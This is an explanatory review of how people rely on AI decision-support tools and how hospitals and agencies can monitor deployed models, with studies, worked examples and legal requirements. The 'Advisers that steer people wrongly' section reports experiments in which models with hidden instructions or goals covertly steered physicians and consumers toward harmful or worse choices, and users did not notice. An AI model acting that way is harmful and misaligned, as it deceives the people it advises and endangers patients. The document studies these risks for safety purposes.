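Some tools write a draft that a clinician then corrects and signs. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents built from standard templates or drafted by a language model, and analysed 117 cases. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

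Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 claims the model had added without support, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A plausible reason is that an invented claim conflicts with what the clinician remembers about the child, while a wrong expansion reads like a normal medical phrase. The clinician has to check the original shorthand to notice it. None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy the researchers rated seriously consequential. These are small numbers from one hospital, but they show that the number of edits is a poor measure of how well someone has checked a draft.

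Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. Residents (doctors in training) edited AI-generated summaries less than physician-written ones. The senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, so a reader who looked for errors could find at least some of them.

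### Advisers that steer people wrongly

A conversational system can generate arguments for a wrong answer and adapt them to the person reading. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care worked through cases from that field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to support correct decisions and the other to steer the physician towards harmful ones. Harmful choices were rare under the first set and made up about half of the targeted decisions under the second. Most of the physicians who made a harmful choice reported nothing unusual about the system, and clinical experience gave no clear protection.

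Members of the public responded similarly in an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and one of these also used established influence tactics. Consulting either one multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser, so an operator who relied on satisfaction ratings would have had little warning.

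Like adversarial examples, these deliberately misleading advisers don't provide an error rate for tools that are meant to give good advice.

### Which signals change decisions

If users defer because they can't tell good advice from bad, more information about the tool's reliability might help. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 US adults recruited online. In each of 40 rounds, participants read a short profile of a real person, judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year, and then learned whether they had been right. Four of the five groups had help from an AI model that was 80% accurate.

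The first group saw only the AI's predictions. The second also knew that the AI was right 80% of the time. The third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people. The table compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of the first group, so a value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following: AI right | Odds of following: AI wrong, high confidence | Odds of following: AI wrong, low confidence |
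|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve people's scores over working without AI. It made them more willing to follow the AI in general, but gave them no way to choose when to follow it. The two signals that varied from case to case did improve scores significantly, from about 31 correct judgements out of 40 to about 33. Both groups shown these signals scored slightly above the AI's own accuracy of 80%.

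In the original data, when the AI was wrong but confident, showing people its accuracy on similar cases nearly doubled the odds that they would follow the wrong prediction, compared with showing the prediction alone. Showing its confidence raised the odds further, but the difference between the two signals was not statistically significant. Most of the original researchers later applied these results to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). They write that showing accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", which the original data do not support.

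The experiment also could not test the idea properly, because the researchers picked only cases in which both signals were above 80% or both were below it. Whenever the confidence was misleading, the accuracy on similar people was misleading too. Accuracy on similar people could be more useful in practice if it sometimes fell when confidence stayed high. Someone would need to test it on such cases, preferably with physicians, who, unlike these participants, seldom learn the right answer straight after each decision.

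Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues show in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that it matters a lot whether the signal is right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The suggestions came from a script and were right half the time.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the tool's confidence was high for right suggestions and low for wrong ones, but by only 2 points when this pattern was reversed. The researchers measured automation bias as the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice to how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 with the first pattern and 0.46 with the reversed one. A similar ratio for the opposite mistake, rejecting right advice, rose from 0.54 to 6.29, which means that under the reversed pattern people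 rejected right advice more often than they accepted it. Low confidence in right suggestions therefore did even more harm than high confidence in wrong ones.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching cases "calibrated", but their condition is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense, which allows confident errors. The 20-point gain is closer to what a perfect failure detector could achieve on these puzzles. The confidence that language models state in words, for example, is often far less reliable than such a detector.

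Explanations can also make a tool's errors harder to catch. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice that was right 73% of the time. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, because the explanations were equally persuasive in both cases. On average, accuracy still rose by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any tool that was right more than 44% of the time.

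In the study of respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues also showed clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the biased model had used. The clinicians' accuracy was 63.9% with these explanations and 61.7% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### When advice helps and people catch errors

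Advice often improves decisions when the tool is much better than its users. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants decided how urgently to refer patients with glaucoma, an eye disease. They were right 51% of the time without AI and significantly more often with it, but they did not match the AI's 80%. Explanations made no significant difference. Only one of the five recommendations each group saw was wrong, so people could gain a lot by following the AI without ever spotting an error. A study can show how well people catch errors only if it reports the cases with wrong advice separately.

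People often have knowledge that the tool lacks. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants classified 15 images of possible skin cancer before they saw an AI's answer. They were right 53% of the time, and the AI was right on 12 of the 15. On two of the three images that the AI got wrong, more than half of the participants were right. But more than half were wrong on six of the 12 that it got right. The participants knew enough to correct some of the AI's errors, but they needed a way to tell when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

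Drafting tools have also produced good results when doctors review their output. In South Korea, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and later edited drafts from a language model. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that independent ratings of correctness averaged 4.38 out of 5 for the edited notes and 4.20 for the handwritten ones. The edited notes were also more complete than the handwritten ones (4.23 against 4.03) but less complete than the unedited drafts (4.34), so human review can remove useful material as well as errors. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges in which physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final notes. It concludes that such drafts can ease the workload when doctors review them carefully, and that the main remaining concern is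 missing details.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people resist wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. Beginners have less knowledge to check an explanation against, so they may treat the explanation itself as evidence. But in the mammography experiment that RSNA describes, wrong advice impaired radiologists at every level of expertise, and the physicians whom Barrit and colleagues tested were also working in their own field.

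The type of error may partly explain this. An experienced doctor can reject an explanation that contradicts established medical knowledge. When a mammography tool misses a tumour, it gives the radiologist nothing specific to check, so the radiologist has to search the image as thoroughly as they would without the tool.

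## What warnings can a deployed decision-support system give?

A radiologist sees one case at a time, but the hospital can monitor thousands of cases together for signs that the tool's answers are getting worse. It has to do this without knowing most of the right answers, because the true outcomes become known late or not at all.

### Deployed systems that gave no sign

In 2018 the Dutch probation service introduced OxRec, a tool that estimates the chance that a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years. Probation officers considered its estimates when advising prosecutors and judges. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) found that every estimate since 2018 had been at least slightly wrong. The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison. It also gave drug problems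 a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The inspectorate measured the effect of these and other faults with a computer simulation of all possible inputs. For general reoffending, the risk category was too low in 14.4% of simulated cases and too high in 6.7%. These are not shares of real people, and the inspectorate did not examine how much the errors changed officers' advice.

Officers had little chance of noticing the errors, since an estimate of 34% looks as plausible as the correct 39%. An internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. Inspectors found the faults in 2025 when they examined the program code, and the probation service has since paused the tool. OxRec is a short formula, not a deep network, but similar faults can occur in the software around any model.

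A system that performs well at first can also get worse. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds.

| System's task | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after six months | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after six months | Delay until outcome is known |
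|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Poor outcome, predicted from CT or MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means that the gap between high and low predicted risks is too large. In the first two systems, the slope fell below 0.9 within the first six months, while the AUROC dropped by only 0.01. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

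Neither evidence from one organisation nor the figure that 91% of models degrade over time can show how common such declines are. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces the 91% figure to a test of 128 combinations of models and datasets, and warns that it doesn't estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

The best-known older case is the first sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, which was a logistic regression rather than a deep network. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.63 at a Michigan hospital system. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later analysis that found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across outside evaluations. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was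 more common.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in 2022 that it had revised the model. It also told TechTarget that most of the pooled studies had tested first-generation models, and that a 2026 study had validated the current one in four health systems. The old figures therefore shouldn't be used to judge the current product.

### Drift tests

Drift monitoring compares a batch of incoming data with a reference batch, usually from a period when the model worked well. Unlike a detector that scores one input at a time, it looks for changes in the data as a whole. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the values of one input into bins and compares the share of the reference data in each bin, rᵢ, with the share of the new data, nᵢ:

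PSI = Σ (nᵢ − rᵢ)·ln(nᵢ/rᵢ)

Suppose half of a hospital's patients used to be over 65. If the share rises to 60%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.04, and if it rises to 70%, the PSI is 0.17. Analysts conventionally treat values above 0.1 as significant. Another test trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on records it hasn't seen, the data have changed.

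A change in the data does not necessarily harm the model. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared drift in the data with harm to the models on eight prediction tasks from supply-chain records, such as choosing the payment terms for an order. Lee trained boosted decision trees on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

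Three drift tests detected a shift on all eight tasks. Lee measured harm as the drop in coverage, where coverage is the share of cases in which a set of suggested answers contains the right one. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 points on another. The test results barely predicted how much coverage fell, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19.

Lee used a generous criterion for detection, counting any PSI above 0.002, a fiftieth of the usual threshold. The tasks also come from the same business records, so tests that use only the inputs were unlikely to tell them apart. The harm depends on which inputs each model uses. Two of the three worst-hit models relied mainly on the order's document number, and almost none of the numbers in the test data had appeared in training. A classifier could also use these numbers to separate old records from new ones even if nothing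 else had changed.

Lee suggests checking before deployment how much a model depends on its most important input. Across the eight tasks, that input's share of total importance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. For simple neural networks, the correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant, so a high share is not yet a warning sign for deep learning.

Hospitals can also monitor whether input data arrives complete and on time. In Kopanitsa's four systems, loss of calibration was associated with more missing inputs and, in most of them, with later arrival of data. It was much more weakly associated with changes in patient demographics. The delivery problems often appeared before performance declined, and a hospital can measure them at each prediction. These are associations in monthly data from four systems, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

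A change in the system's outputs can also be a warning. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) described a breast-screening site that upgraded the software of its X-ray equipment. The AI tool's recall rate then tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies. Staff noticed because the change was so large, and a new threshold solved the problem. A change that made the tool flag too few studies might attract less attention, since it would reduce the workload.

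### An alarm for harmful shift only

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed an alarm that should react to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. It works with tabular foundation models, neural networks that take a table of labelled examples together with new cases and predict the missing labels without further training. The alarm, called CALD, works as follows:

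1. The operator sets aside some labelled familiar cases as an "anchor".
2. The model predicts labels for a batch of new cases.
3. A short round of training pushes the last part of the network to contradict those predictions while staying right on the anchor.
4. The operator measures the remaining loss on the anchor.

On familiar data the two training goals conflict, because the changes that overturn correct predictions also damage the anchor answers, so the loss stays high. On badly shifted data the model is less certain of its predictions, so training can overturn them with less damage to the anchor answers, and the loss is lower. Repeating the procedure on K familiar batches gives the normal range of losses, and the alarm goes off if a new batch's loss falls in the lowest share α of that range.

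If the new batch is familiar, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 5% and K = 99, that is 6%, or up to 22 false alarms a year on average from a daily check. The proof of this bound requires settings fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the main benchmark results, for which Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using data they knew had shifted.

On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and handled harmless ones better. A theorem that the loss decreases under shift covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it.

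### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction puts the warning into the answer itself. The system returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and a large set tells the user that the case is doubtful. The method guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability of at least 1 − α. The steps are:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model didn't train on.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model assigns little probability to the right label. The simplest score is one minus that probability.
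3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the target is 80%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-smallest score. If the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, then q is 0.60, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. If the probabilities for an X-ray are 85% for pneumonia, 10% for heart failure and 5% for neither, the system returns only pneumonia. If they are 48%, 42% and 10%, it returns both diseases. If no label reaches 40%, the set is empty and a person should take the case.

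The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the nine old cases and the new one is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new case's score is therefore equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set contains the right label if the rank is eight or lower, which has a probability of 8/10. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

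A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. Suppose that a new scanner makes the model assign the right label a probability below 40% in half of all cases. Because q was calculated from the old cases, it stays at 0.60, and coverage drops to 50% without triggering a warning. The table shows the results for six of Lee's tasks, where the target coverage was 90%.

| What the model predicted | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
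|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the three worst cases, the sets became smaller while coverage fell sharply. A user who took a small set as a sign of certainty would have trusted the tool more as it stopped working. The figures are averages over 50 training runs, and results for some tasks varied widely between runs.

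Even without shift, the guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average. Coverage of 90% over 1,000 patients could mean 95% for 900 adults and 45% for 100 children. The prediction sets for the children would then usually omit the right answer, even though the system met its overall target.

An adaptive version of the method enlarges the sets after each miss and shrinks them after each success. On the three worst tasks, it raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points. But for the sales group, the sets grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful. The adaptive version must also receive the right answer soon after each prediction, so it helps little where outcomes take months to become known.

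### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Importance weighting can give an operator an estimate of current accuracy instead of a general sign of change. It reweights old labelled cases so that their mix matches the incoming data. Suppose a model was right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, expected accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, assuming accuracy within each age group has stayed the same.

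Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how this assumption can fail, with the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One input is how much each person listens. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. People who have stopped listening are more likely to leave, but a software fault doesn't change whether anyone plans to leave.

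A made-up example shows why we can't tell from the inputs alone which has happened. Of 1,000 past subscribers, 100 were inactive, and 60% of them (60) left. Of the 900 active ones, 5% (45) left. A simple model predicts that inactive subscribers will leave and all others will stay, so it was right in 60 + 855 = 915 cases. Now 500 subscribers show zero activity.

| | 400 more people stopped listening | A fault erased 400 active people's records |
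|---|---|---|
| Subscribers with zero recorded activity | 500 | 500 |
| Predicted to leave | 500 | 500 |
| Correct predictions of leaving | 300 | 80 |
| Correct predictions of staying | 475 | 475 |
| **Accuracy** | **77.5%** | **55.5%** |

The recorded activity, the predictions and any confidence scores are the same in both columns, so a monitor that uses only these will give the same result in both, whatever its formula. Importance weighting gives 77.5% each time, which is right in the first case and 22 points too high in the second. In the second case, the relation between recorded activity and leaving has changed, and only outcomes or knowledge from outside the model's data can reveal this. *Evaluation Blindness* calls a failure structurally blind if no function of the available signals can detect it, and incidentally blind if a suitable monitor was possible but nobody installed it.

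Leest and colleagues compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which makes the opposite assumption, that records have changed but people's outcomes have not. They tested both on real subscription data with simulated shifts. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
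|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the kind of change it assumes. When both kinds of change occurred, both methods did worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed.

Their own solution uses records of how the software produced each input, such as a note that a match failed. The operator reproduces the same faults in old labelled data, reweights those data using inputs that the faults did not affect, and runs the model on the result. In the made-up example, the log would show failed matches for about 44% of users. Erasing the activity of a random 44% of the old users gives an accuracy of about 55.5%. The operator also learns that repairing the fault would restore accuracy to 91.5%, which helps the operator decide what to fix first.

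In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources of change generally improved the estimates, but the main tests assumed that the operator had already identified every fault. The method also can't detect a new relation between true inputs and outcomes. For example, if a competitor halved its price and active listeners began to leave, no software log would record it.

### Auditing the outcomes

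People can detect a change of that kind only by comparing predictions with what happened. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits of AI results against a reference, ideally a pathology result or the patient's final outcome. In its example, the rate of disagreement between radiologists and a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The department could then review the cases where they disagreed and monitor the tool more closely until it found the cause.

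The errors an audit can find depend on which cases it reviews. The simplest audit in the guidance reviews only the X-rays the tool flagged, so it finds false alarms but no missed cases. A fuller audit also searches radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs that the tool missed. This search works less well if the radiologists saw the tool's answer first and accepted it, because their reports would then omit the same collapsed lungs.

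If the tool reports normal X-rays on its own, there are no human reports to compare with the tool's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the tool has called normal. The samples have to be large, because if the tool wrongly clears two X-rays in every 1,000, 37% of monthly samples of 500 will contain no errors.

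Audits also come late. An outcome audit of OxRec would have had to wait two years for each group of offenders, although it could still have exposed the problem long before 2025. A drift test might never have exposed it, because such tests detect change and the formulas were wrong from the first day. Comparing the software's output with the published formula on a few test cases would have revealed the fault before anyone used the tool.

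Kopanitsa also notes that a useful warning can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without treatment, and early treatment prevents this in 20 of those 40. An audit then finds that only 20 of the 100 got worse, so the tool appears to have raised 80 false alarms when it actually raised 60.

Software updates are a special case because the old version can serve as the comparison. Carey, in *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*, describes a test at a Cleveland hospital that ran two versions of a tool for measuring calcium in the heart's arteries on the same 110 scans. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports that the new version gave systematically lower scores, which moved some patients into a different risk category. The comparison alone can't show which version is more accurate,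 but radiologists preferred the old one in most cases and don't rely on the update.

### Handing the work back to people

A warning is useful only if someone has decided in advance what to do about it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a warning threshold and a stop threshold for each measure. Crossing either threshold should lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, if safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. The department should also have a plan for returning to an earlier version. Retraining should wait until the cause is clear, since a model trained on faulty records may learn their errors.

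Suspending a decision-support system requires people who can take over its work. The Dutch inspectorate considered it logical to switch OxRec off if the probation service couldn't repair it quickly, but the service said this would seriously disrupt its operations. An organisation that can't work without a tool may keep using it even after learning that the tool's answers are wrong.

Some cases should go to a person from the start. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example of an AI tool that moves urgent head scans to the top of a radiologist's list but isn't approved for children. A radiographer sees bleeding on a child's scan and says nothing, assuming the tool will give it priority. The scan waits for hours. The department then changes its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list. That rule depends only on the patient's age, so it works regardless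 of the model's confidence.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Providers must also monitor performance after sale. These articles don't require a warning with each doubtful answer.

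The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the binding dates depend on the final amendment. Systems that public authorities already use have longer to comply. The inspectorate concludes that OxRec is high-risk and that the Act will apply to it from 2030.

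It is debatable whether the Act covers such a tool. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine the boundary between traditional statistics and artificial intelligence. The boundary matters in practice because a simple formula can fail as silently as a neural network.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform in use. Great Britain strengthened a similar duty in June 2025. Since 1 October 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, UK hospitals have also had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must list the company, product, current version and years of installation, but it need not include how often the software is wrong.
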